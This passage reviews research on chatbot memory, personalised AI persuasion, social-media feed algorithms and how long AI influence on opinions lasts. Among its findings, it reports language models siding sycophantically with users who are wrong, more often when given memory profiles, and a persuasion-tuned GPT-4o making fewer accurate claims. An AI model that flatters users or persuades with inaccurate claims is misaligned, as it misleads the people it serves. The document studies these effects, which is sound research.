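A memory can also distort an answer on an unrelated subject. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 cases, each pairing a question with a set of memories about an invented user. In 200 cases, the question concerned one part of the user's life and some of the memories came from another. A model failed these cases if an irrelevant memory influenced its answer, which the researchers call cross-domain leakage. Another 200 tested whether stored beliefs or traits biased an answer that should have been objective. In the remaining 100, the model needed the memories to answer well.

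| Model | Irrelevant memory influenced the answer | Stored belief or trait biased the answer | Failed to use a helpful memory fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning version) | 91% | 100% | 12% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

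These rates are high partly because the researchers searched for questions that triggered failures and, for the first two kinds of test, counted a question as failed if any one of three answers was bad. If each answer independently had a 50% chance of being bad, a model would fail 87.5% of the questions, about as many as GPT-4o did. The table is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often memory makes an ordinary answer worse. All of these models also have successors.

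In control tests, Pulipaka and colleagues swapped the memories at random between questions, and leakage fell to between a half and a twelfth of its earlier rate. So leakage, unlike general agreeableness, depends heavily on which memories the system holds, and deleting the right one could reduce it. Switching memory off also substantially reduced sycophancy but did not eliminate it.

The researchers also tried supplying only memories that were similar enough to the question. As they raised the similarity threshold, average leakage fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but the rate at which the models failed to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. A user who turns memory off faces much the same tradeoff, because the chatbot will no longer bring her divorce into a question about tax but will also no longer take her nut allergy into account.

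### Persuasion with and without personal data

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether personal data help a model change people's views. In the experiment, 900 people each held a ten-minute written debate with either another participant or GPT-4, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

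The researchers compared the results with debates between two people who had no personal data about each other. Participants had 81.2% higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent when they debated GPT-4 and it had their personal data. The odds were 21.9% higher when GPT-4 lacked the data, a difference that could be due to chance. Human opponents gained no measurable advantage from the data.

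The important comparison for a reset is between GPT-4 with the personal data and GPT-4 without them. The original paper reported a significant advantage for personalisation, but it contained a calculation error, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) fixed that September in *Author Correction*. The corrected odds were 48.7% higher with the data, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher (P = 0.07). With only 150 debates in each group, the result is consistent with either a large benefit from personal data or none.

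A far larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), gives a more precise answer. It reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

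Hackenburg and colleagues personalised the conversations in three ways. They gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for holding it. They trained others on earlier conversations labelled with this information and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party. They trained a separate model on the same data to score possible replies, so that the chatbot could send the one most likely to persuade the participant.

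Without personalisation, the conversations moved opinions by 8.5 points. According to the Hackenburg and colleagues manuscript, personalisation added an average of 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any of the experiments. Other changes had much larger effects:

| Change to the chatbot | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving it personal data | 0.43 |
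| Using a model trained with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling it to argue with facts and evidence, instead of only telling it to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing its replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | 3.50 |

The most persuasive chatbots filled their replies with checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so personal data added about as much as one or two extra claims. The claims didn't all have to be true. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to persuade by giving information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

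The two studies may not conflict, because Salvi and colleagues' wide interval includes effects as small as the one in Britain. If the effects do differ, one reason could be that Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Choosing an argument that suits the listener may matter more in so little space than in a nine-minute conversation, where a chatbot can make many arguments and some may persuade. The participants also came from different countries, and in the debates each had to argue for an assigned side.

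Other experiments have mostly found little or no benefit from personalisation. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* reports that GPT-4's messages persuaded people, but that tailoring them to the reader's demographic traits didn't make them more persuasive. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) defended that study but agreed with their critics that it didn't rule out a benefit, since better models or methods might reveal one. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two further survey experiments in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. PsyPost (2026) reports that opposing arguments moved people by about 2.5 to 4 points, and that neither personalised messages nor interactive chats did better than a single generic message.

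Nobody has yet combined enough experiments to show how much an AI system's influence depends on knowing the user. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly used personalisation. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) still described the evidence as mixed: messages tailored to personality or values can outperform generic ones, but other large studies find that tailoring adds little to a strong generic prompt. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that the results may conflict because researchers personalise in different ways, and it points to work that favours using personality traits and moral values over demographic data. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) argues that researchers should ask which kind of personalisation works best, and by how much, instead of whether it works at all.

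This matters for chatbot memory, which Dash and colleagues found often includes psychological details. None of the large persuasion experiments gave a model two years of someone's plans and worries. The best estimate for a model that knows a person only from a short questionnaire is 0.43 points, which may be too low for a chatbot that someone has confided in.

### What a chatbot can infer with its memory off

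A chatbot with no stored memories can still infer things about a user from her messages. Suppose the woman opens a temporary chat and asks for exercises she can do before the school run without hurting her knee. Her request shows that she probably has a child, little time in the morning and a bad knee. The phrase "school run" also suggests that she lives in Britain or Ireland.

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) uses the term implicit personalisation for when a model infers a user's background from cues in the conversation and changes its answers accordingly. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested five models with matched pairs of conversations. In each pair, one conversation contained cues associated with a demographic group, although the user never stated an identity, and the other was neutral. The cues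 changed the models' recommendations, and these changes correlated with a pattern in the models' internal activity, with correlations of up to 0.87.

Yan and colleagues could suppress a cue's influence by removing this pattern, which often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics. Removing it requires access to the model's internals. An ordinary user can give the instruction or try to leave out the cues, but leaving them out is difficult. According to *Beyond PII* (2025), tools that remove names and places from a message do little against indirect clues, such as a landmark that identifies the city.

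Longer conversations give a model more clues about the user. After the two-week study, Jain and colleagues asked the models to guess each student's political views from the chats, which were mostly about everyday matters such as coursework, food and travel. GPT 4.1 Mini guessed at least somewhat accurately for 71% of the students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. *From Preference Data to Personalization* also found that relevant conversation increased inappropriate agreement even when the model had no profile of the user. Someone who turns memory off but keeps a single chat open for weeks may therefore still get many of the effects they wanted to avoid.

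In the British persuasion experiments, the chatbots that received no personal data could still respond to what participants told them, so the 8.5 points may include some personalisation. In one test, a 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 3.6 points more. The difference could come partly from the model adapting to the person's replies and partly from the larger number of arguments that fit into a conversation. The experiment can't separate these two effects, but a memory reset wouldn't remove either of them.

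### Influence that is the same for everyone

The rest of a chatbot's influence comes from its default opinions, tone and phrasing. In Jain and colleagues' test, models without any context sided 30% to 73% of the time, depending on the model, with users who were in the wrong. A user who deletes everything goes back to their chatbot's rate, so for this kind of agreement, the choice of chatbot can matter as much as the memory setting.

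Defaults also affect which options people hear about. Jain and colleagues asked the models to explain one policy that the American government could implement on a topic such as immigration or healthcare, so each model had to choose from dozens of possible answers. When the models had no context, the same students rated both models' explanations for closeness to their own views, on a scale where 3 means "somewhat similar". GPT 4.1 Mini scored 3.22 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 2.64. The study didn't measure whether the explanations changed anyone's mind, but a person who takes the first suggestion may never consider the alternatives, and clearing her history wouldn't change that.

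Companies can change these defaults for all their users at once. The two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, about eight times the effect of personal data, and Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap to the training OpenAI gave the newer version. A user who had switched off memory, cookies and advert personalisation would still have received the more persuasive model. The 8.5 points show how far a model can move people without knowing them. They are limited evidence of how far an ordinary chat about tax or housing does, because chatbots in everyday use aren't usually instructed to persuade people of a political position.

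Repeated use can also affect people whether or not the chatbot remembers them. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot remembered earlier sessions for one group, had a summary of a questionnaire about the participant for another, and had no personal information for the third. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and rated it as more competent and useful. Neither form of personalisation significantly changed these increases.

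Memory had some smaller effects. People whose chatbot remembered them began to disclose personal details at a faster rate, and in a final task they may have accepted slightly more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions, though no more of its impossible ones. People in the memory group and the group without personalisation became less comfortable asking other people for advice, while those in the questionnaire group showed no similar decline. Every group used a chatbot, so some of the changes common to all three may have come from answering the same questions every day.

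### What switching memory off would remove

Suppose a personalised message moves a reader's opinion by 10 points and a generic one by 9. If she disables memory before the chatbot writes the message, she avoids one point, or a tenth of the influence. The table lists measured values beside these invented ones. The results without personal data represent the influence that would remain after a perfect reset.

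| | With personal data | Without | Avoided by withholding the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example: change in opinion | 10 points | 9 points | 1 point (10%) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues: change in opinion | 8.9 points | 8.5 points | 0.43 points (5%) |
| Jain and colleagues: sycophantic answers, GPT 4.1 Mini | 89% | 73% | 16 percentage points (18%) |
| Jain and colleagues: sycophantic answers, Claude Sonnet 4 | 69% | 36% | 33 percentage points (48%) |
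| Jain and colleagues: sycophantic answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 30% | 45 percentage points (60%) |

The rows about opinion measure a change in people, while those about sycophancy measure a change in the chatbot's answers, so they can't be averaged into one share. They do suggest that memory matters more for confirming what someone already thinks than for persuading them of something new. The persuasion experiments would miss most of this confirmation, because they measure movement towards a position the researchers chose. If the woman asks whether to keep buying supplements and the chatbot approves, her opinion doesn't move, though without the memory profile the chatbot might have told her to stop.

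Disabling memory avoids the extra point only for messages the reader hasn't yet seen. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants from their first experiment after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. If the invented message's effect faded at the same rate, about four of its 10 points would remain after a month, even if the reader had deleted the chatbot's memory on the first day.

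## Do political views return when the algorithm is switched off?

Part of the effect of a few minutes' persuasive chat with a chatbot lasts for a month, and people can use an algorithmic feed for years. Several platforms let users switch to a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they follow. Two large experiments found no sign that users' political views drift back after this switch. One of them also found that people's views do change when they switch the algorithm on, so its influence may last after it is switched off.

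### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between an algorithmic feed called "For you" and a chronological one called "Following". Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, asked them which feed they already used, and randomly assigned each to one of the two for about seven weeks that summer. Participants earned a few dollars for keeping to their assigned feed and answering a second survey, which 4,965 completed. About 85% said they had kept to the feed always or most of the time.

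Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and the rest used the chronological feed. Random assignment produced four groups. Of those who began on the chronological feed, 626 stayed on it and 580 switched the algorithm on. Of those who began on the algorithmic feed, 1,918 stayed on it and 1,841 switched the algorithm off. The researchers compared the people who switched with those who started on the same feed and stayed.

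| | Began on the chronological feed: stayed → switched algorithm on | Difference (points) | Began on the algorithmic feed: stayed → switched algorithm off | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican-leaning policy priorities | 37.8% → 42.5% | +4.7 | 43.3% → 44.3% | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% → 25.2% | +5.5 | 23.4% → 22.4% | −1.0 |
| Unfavourable view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% → 40.9% | +7.4 | 41.0% → 40.2% | −0.8 |
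| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% → 82.1% | +5.2 | 80.5% → 78.9% | −1.6 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% → 11.7% | +3.7 | 9.8% → 10.0% | +0.2 |

The first row shows how much participants prioritised issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. All the differences are statistically significant for people who switched the algorithm on, and none are for people who switched it off. The algorithm changed the answer of roughly one person in eighteen on the Trump question.

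Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, measured in standard deviations, which compare a shift with the usual spread of answers. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved them another 0.02 in the same direction, a shift that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was large enough to detect a full reversal, which would have been a shift of 0.12 in the opposite direction. Judging by the published P value, the data for switching off are compatible with anything from a shift of about 0.03 away from the conservative direction to one of about 0.06 towards it.

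Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other (affective polarisation). The shift in opinions seemed to come from Republicans and independents rather than Democrats, who hardly moved, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

After seven weeks with the algorithm, the people who had switched it on gave much the same answers as those who had been using it all along (42.5% against 43.3% on priorities, and 40.9% against 41.0% on Zelensky). This would fit an effect that mostly appears within weeks and then lasts. The similarity could also be a coincidence, because the two groups differed in other ways.

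### How followed accounts could preserve the influence

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm introduces people to accounts, people follow some of them, and the follows remain when the algorithm goes.

To see what the algorithm promoted, the researchers asked participants to run a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, then used a language model to classify the posts. News organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feeds but only 11.3% in the algorithmic ones. Political activists supplied more of the algorithmic feeds (27.3%, compared with 21.5% of the chronological ones), and conservative posts were also more common there (17.1%, compared with 14.6%). Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, but their share was only slightly higher in the algorithmic feeds (33.0%, compared with 32.0%).

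After the final survey, the researchers collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. People who had switched the algorithm on followed a larger number of conservative accounts, especially those of activists, than people who had stayed on the chronological feed. They did not follow a larger number of liberal accounts or news outlets.

These follows also changed their chronological feeds. Among people who had begun on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed by 9.0 percentage points, from about 15% to 24%. If they had gone back to "Following" that day, they would have kept seeing many of the people the algorithm had introduced them to.

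The 9-point estimate may be too high. The proportion of people who followed any conservative account rose by only 3.7 points, so even if these extra followers had seen nothing but conservative posts, they would have raised the average by just 3.7 points. The rest of the increase could have arisen because people who already followed such accounts added more, or because the researchers classified posts and accounts by separate methods. But the estimate is also based on perhaps 150 people, since only 599 participants ran the extension at the end and about a quarter of all participants had begun on the chronological feed. Its confidence interval is 2.6 to 15.5 points.

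The results for people who switched the algorithm off also fit the explanation. They saw more posts from news outlets and fewer from liberal activists, but the share of conservative posts did not change significantly, and neither did the kinds of accounts they followed. These figures also come from the 599 people with the extension, and Gauthier and colleagues advise caution.

A list of followed accounts is hard to assign to either the system or the person in the earlier model. X stores the list, so it belongs to the system, S, but the user built it herself and may regard it as her own taste. Suppose the woman who watches fitness videos follows 40 trainers and found 12 of them through recommendations. A chronological feed will still show her posts from all 12. A reset on Instagram or TikTok wouldn't remove them, since neither clears the list. The European right to a feed without profiling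 doesn't remove them either, because such a feed can still rely on a list that profiling helped to build.

The follows may also be a result of the change in opinion. A user whom the algorithm persuaded that the Trump investigations were unfair might then look for accounts that agree with her, and she could keep that opinion after unfollowing them all. Gauthier and colleagues randomised the feed but not the follows, so they can't say how much the follows contribute. This matters for undoing the influence, because a user can clear a list of follows in an afternoon but has no such control over a changed opinion. Deliberate unfollowing also has effects of its own.

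### The people who switched on and the people who switched off

No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again as part of the experiment. Conservative opinions rose among people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, but did not fall among a separate group who switched the other way. Concluding that the influence persists therefore requires assuming that the algorithm had earlier affected the second group in much the same way as it affected the first.

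Users of the chronological feed were slightly older than users of the algorithmic feed (51.6 years on average against 50.1), more often white (82% against 77%) and more often college-educated (63% against 56%). They also used X more often, and more of them used it to follow serious news. Gauthier and colleagues therefore reweighted the data, giving more weight to participants whose characteristics were rarer in their own group than in the other, until the two groups matched on the measured characteristics. The results held. The researchers also used each person's characteristics to predict which feed that person was likely to have chosen. This prediction made no significant difference to how people responded to a switch, but the feed they had actually been using did.

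Reweighting can't balance traits that the researchers didn't measure, as Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge. They give the examples of autonomy and a desire for control, which might lead someone to seek out the chronological feed and also change how she reacts to new content. Perhaps people who avoid the algorithm do so because posts by activists affect them strongly, while those who leave it on scroll past political posts. In that case, the algorithm never changed the second group's views, so there was no change for switching it off to reverse.

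Another difficulty is that many of the people who began the experiment on the chronological feed had presumably used the algorithm before. Twitter introduced it in 2016, and users had to actively choose the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016. If its influence had lasted fully, turning it on again should have changed these people's views little, but their views moved. Their earlier exposure may have been brief, or the algorithm of 2023 may have promoted different things, but the old influence may also have faded.

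Some descriptions of the study blur the distinction between the two groups. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) reports that users exposed to the algorithm followed right-wing activists and "continued to follow these accounts even after the algorithm was switched off". The paper's abstract has a similar sentence, and *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) repeats the claim. However, the researchers collected the lists of followed accounts only once, after the final survey, so they could not compare the same people's lists before and after the algorithm was switched off. The people who switched it off were a different group, and their follows resembled those of people who left it on. That suggests people don't tidy their lists when they change feeds, but it doesn't show which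 of those accounts the algorithm had recommended.

PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) reports that the researchers suspect a first exposure leaves "a permanent mark" on behaviour, but seven weeks of data can't show that the effect is permanent. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the philosopher Belén Laspra calls the persistence a hypothesis, and the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán says nobody knows whether the effect lasts, grows or fades.

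An experiment could settle much of this by moving the same people in both directions. Researchers would recruit users of the chronological feed and randomly divide them into four groups:

| Group | Weeks 1–7 | Weeks 8–14 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Chronological feed | Chronological feed |
| B | Algorithmic feed | Algorithmic feed |
| C | Algorithmic feed | Chronological feed |
| D | Algorithmic feed | Chronological feed, with the list of followed accounts restored to how it was in week 1 |

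If group C were still more conservative than group A in week 14, the algorithm's influence would have lasted after it was switched off. If D had returned to A's level and C had not, the accounts C still followed would be responsible. If neither C nor D had moved back, the effect would have persisted in the users' own views. Group B would show how far opinions had moved with the algorithm still on.

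At the precision Gauthier and colleagues achieved, such an experiment would need about 2,400 participants per group for a good chance of detecting a residual effect half as large as the original. Participants would have to be people who had already chosen the chronological feed. Only about a quarter of active users in the study had done so, which means researchers would have to screen about 40,000 people. The results would also mainly describe people who avoid the algorithm. Most users keep the default feed, and hardly any of them could serve as an unexposed comparison, so a study of this majority would probably have to start with people opening their first account.

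### Facebook and Instagram without the algorithm

The other large experiment tested only the switch from the default algorithmic feed to a chronological one. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to make this switch for a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 American election.

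The change greatly altered what people saw, and they spent much less time on both platforms. Their feeds contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also contained less abusive language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But over three months the researchers detected no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

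Lasting influence could produce this result. Suppose that years ago the algorithm raised its users' support for some policy from 50% to 55%, and that support has stayed there because of the accounts they follow or their convictions. In the experiment, both the people who keep the algorithm and those who lose it stay at 55%. If the algorithm had never changed anyone's mind, both groups would be at 50%. The experiment finds no difference in either case. In terms of the earlier model, it compares Y(S₁, P₁) with something close to Y(S₀, P₁), so it can't detect a residual effect, however large.

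Switching off the algorithm on X therefore gave a null result, as it did on Meta, and Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the accounts users follow may explain both. But the Meta result has other possible explanations, several of which require no lasting influence.

The results may depend partly on what the researchers measured. Polarisation was among the main outcomes in the Meta experiment, and on X affective polarisation didn't change even when people switched the algorithm on. The opinions that did change on X were about current events and policy priorities, which are probably easier to shift. However, Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment that changed affective polarisation by moving hostile partisan posts up or down in X's feed.

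The setting may also have mattered, because during a presidential campaign people hear about politics from television, friends and the candidates themselves. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that most people have fairly stable attitudes on subjects they care about, and that briefly changing one source of information while the rest stay the same often has no measurable effect. Politics is also a small part of what people see on Facebook. The chronological feed may also have had opposing effects, since it showed people more untrustworthy content but also more moderate voices.

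A related experiment tested whether the accounts people already follow held their opinions in place. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that researchers reduced what 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third during the same election. They found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. This counts somewhat against followed accounts as the explanation on Facebook, though two thirds of the like-minded content remained, and the sources were not specifically ones the algorithm had recommended. In another of the Meta studies, removing reshared posts for three months cut the amount of political news people saw but again left their attitudes unchanged, according to Princeton's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

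These experiments also changed the feeds of individuals while everyone else's feeds stayed the same. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* finds that chronological feeds make a debate consistently less segregated, an effect visible only when researchers study the whole system. Switching everyone on a platform to a chronological feed might therefore change what people write and whom they answer, which no experiment on scattered volunteers would detect.

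The null result from Meta is therefore compatible with lasting influence but does little to support it. The evidence from X is stronger because it includes people whose opinions changed when the algorithm was switched on.

### Leaving the platform altogether

A user who deactivates her account stops seeing both the algorithm's recommendations and the accounts she follows. If followed accounts preserve the algorithm's influence, deactivating should change political views more than switching to a chronological feed does. In two experiments, researchers paid Americans to deactivate their accounts before an election.

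Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020) had people leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, 2024) offered a randomly chosen 27% of participants $150 to stay away from Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. The others received $25 to stay away for one week, so the comparison measures the effect of about five extra weeks away.

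| | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,897 | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Polarisation on political issues | Fell by 0.10 standard deviations | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Affective polarisation | Fell by 0.06, not significant | Fell by 0.03, not significant | Fell by 0.03, not significant |
| Use after people returned | Large, lasting reduction | 23% less time than the comparison group | 15% less time than the comparison group |

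The 2020 experiment was far larger, and it rules out an effect on issue polarisation half as big as the effect found in 2018. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people hear political opinions from so many sources during a presidential campaign that losing one makes little difference. The two experiments also asked people about different issues.

Leaving Facebook in 2020 did reduce people's participation in politics, by 0.17 standard deviations, mostly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. They were no less likely to vote. They became worse at telling real recent news events from invented ones, as people had in 2018, though they may have become slightly better at recognising false stories that were circulating. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports an experiment during the 2022 French presidential election in which people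 who left Facebook also knew less about the news.

Leaving Facebook may also have reduced votes for Donald Trump. The estimated effect is equivalent to 1.3% of his voters switching to Joe Biden. It narrowly missed the significance threshold that Allcott and colleagues had set in advance to account for testing many outcomes. People's opinion of Trump also barely changed, which makes a real effect on votes less likely. The study found no such effect from leaving Instagram.

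Gauthier and colleagues think followed accounts may explain why deactivation has had political effects when a chronological feed has had none. The results for 2018 and the possible loss of votes in 2020 are only weak evidence for this. Deactivation also removes family news and adverts and changes how people spend a large part of their evening, any of which could cause a political effect. People also spent some of the freed time on other feeds. Among those whose app use the researchers tracked, people who left Facebook replaced about a quarter of their usual time there with Instagram, other social apps and news apps. People who left Instagram replaced more than half of theirs with similar apps.

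Meta reactivated the accounts the day after the election, and Allcott and colleagues ran a rare follow-up survey between 9 and 23 December. They found no significant differences in affective polarisation, trust in the election or opinions of Trump. This provides almost no evidence about whether political effects last, because the November survey had found no significant differences on these questions either, and so no effect that could fade.

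The habit of using the platforms did change, and the change lasted. At the end of December, almost two months after the payments stopped, people who had taken the longer break were still less likely to open Facebook or Instagram. They could return to their accounts at any time and the feeds were running as before, so it was the people who had changed. Five more weeks away had weakened a habit built over years of daily use. Time away may also have changed how people judged Facebook, since those who left it came to trust its political information slightly less.

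## What remains in a person after the AI is gone?

Conversations with chatbots, like time away from Facebook, can have lasting effects on people. Several teams have estimated how much of the effect remains by surveying people again weeks or months after a conversation.

Researchers usually report the share of the effect that remains. If a chatbot moves people 10 points further than a control group on the day they use it, and they are still 4 points ahead of that group a month later, 40% of the effect remains. Researchers need to measure the control group both times because people can also change over that month for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

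An AI's residual effect on a person can disappear because she goes back to where she was, or because everyone else catches up. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people had one session with a chatbot that encouraged them to see their breakup differently. A month later, their distress had fallen by 9.8 points since the start, compared with 7.3 points in the control group. The chatbot's advantage was smaller than it had been after a week, but its users hadn't relapsed. Between the two surveys, distress fell by another 2.6 points in the control group and 1.5 points among the chatbot's users, though the difference between those two figures could be chance.

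### Conspiracy beliefs two months later

The best-known evidence that a chatbot's influence can last comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In the study, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds, or about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated subject.

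In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers asked again after ten days and after two months and found no significant change from the level just after the conversation. They estimated the change over two months at 0.03 points, with an interval of about 2.3 points either way, so nearly all of the effect remained. Even if the 14% of participants who didn't answer the follow-up had all gone back to their original belief, the average effect would still have been 12.7 points.

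These figures come from the original manuscript, and the data behind it had errors. In 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand added corrected files to the study's data archive, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The archive's summary still lists a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The exact numbers may shift a little, but there is no sign that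 the main finding will be overturned.

Losing a false belief is a lasting change, as is learning Portuguese from recommended videos, and hardly anyone would want a reset to undo either.

The effect may also extend beyond the belief under discussion, but the evidence is mixed. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports similar conversations held within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and of the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both cases, the chatbot reduced participants' belief in their own theories by about 7 points compared with the control group.

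The researchers also looked at beliefs about later events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump, police found a second gunman on his property. People who had been through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about it, compared with the others. The follow-up to the Kirk experiment, a month later, covered an attack on a church in Michigan. The earlier conversation made no clear difference to conspiracy beliefs about that attack (0.5 points, within chance). It seemed to lower general conspiracy beliefs by 3.3 points, but that result only just reached significance. Costello and colleagues call the evidence for later effects suggestive, which seems right.

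### Political opinions fade

Shifts in political opinion seem to fade much faster. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, published in 2025, more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost 4 points towards Trump on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points towards Harris, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A month later roughly a third of the effect, or about one point, was left, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). In Canada and Poland the immediate shifts were larger, around 10 points.

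A third is close to the 36% to 42% that Hackenburg and colleagues found after a month in Britain. In a newer British study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a policy with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. The human persuaders included champion debaters and professional canvassers. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of about 4,000 re-rated their opinions, between five and ten months after the conversation.

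| | Immediate effect | Effect at follow-up (median 10 months) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human persuader | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

Some of the AI's influence seems to have lasted, but the estimate of its later effect is imprecise, and the true share remaining could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. If people kept 39% of the influence each month, almost none would remain after ten months. The loss therefore probably slows down, with most of the shift disappearing in the first weeks and a small part lasting. The comparison is inexact because the one-month figure comes from other models and other issues.

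An average of 14% could also combine very different individual results. Everyone may have kept a little of the shift, which would leave no one with a substantially changed opinion, or one person in seven may have kept all of it while the others went back to their old opinion.

It is unclear why changes in conspiracy beliefs last longer than changes in opinions on policy. The chatbots relied heavily on facts and evidence in both cases, so the style of argument probably doesn't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that voters hear the other side again within days, whereas someone who stops believing the moon landing was faked may seldom hear a new argument for it. But some participants in the 2024 experiment had chosen theories about election fraud or the pandemic, which people hear about all the time. Another possibility is that the model rebutted the particular evidence each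 believer had given, which left the belief without support. These explanations are guesses, because the experiments didn't vary the factors separately.

Effects on behaviour may fade too. In a further experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than a control group. When the researchers offered another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they detected no effect of the earlier conversation. But the charity had already received the first donation. Similarly, a week of influence is long enough to affect a vote or a purchase, which still stands after the influence fades.

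### Small doses over eight weeks

Most follow-up studies begin with one concentrated conversation in which the chatbot argues openly for its side. Ordinary use is longer and more diffuse. A chatbot with a slight slant might talk to the same person every day, and each conversation could reinforce any effect that remained from the last.

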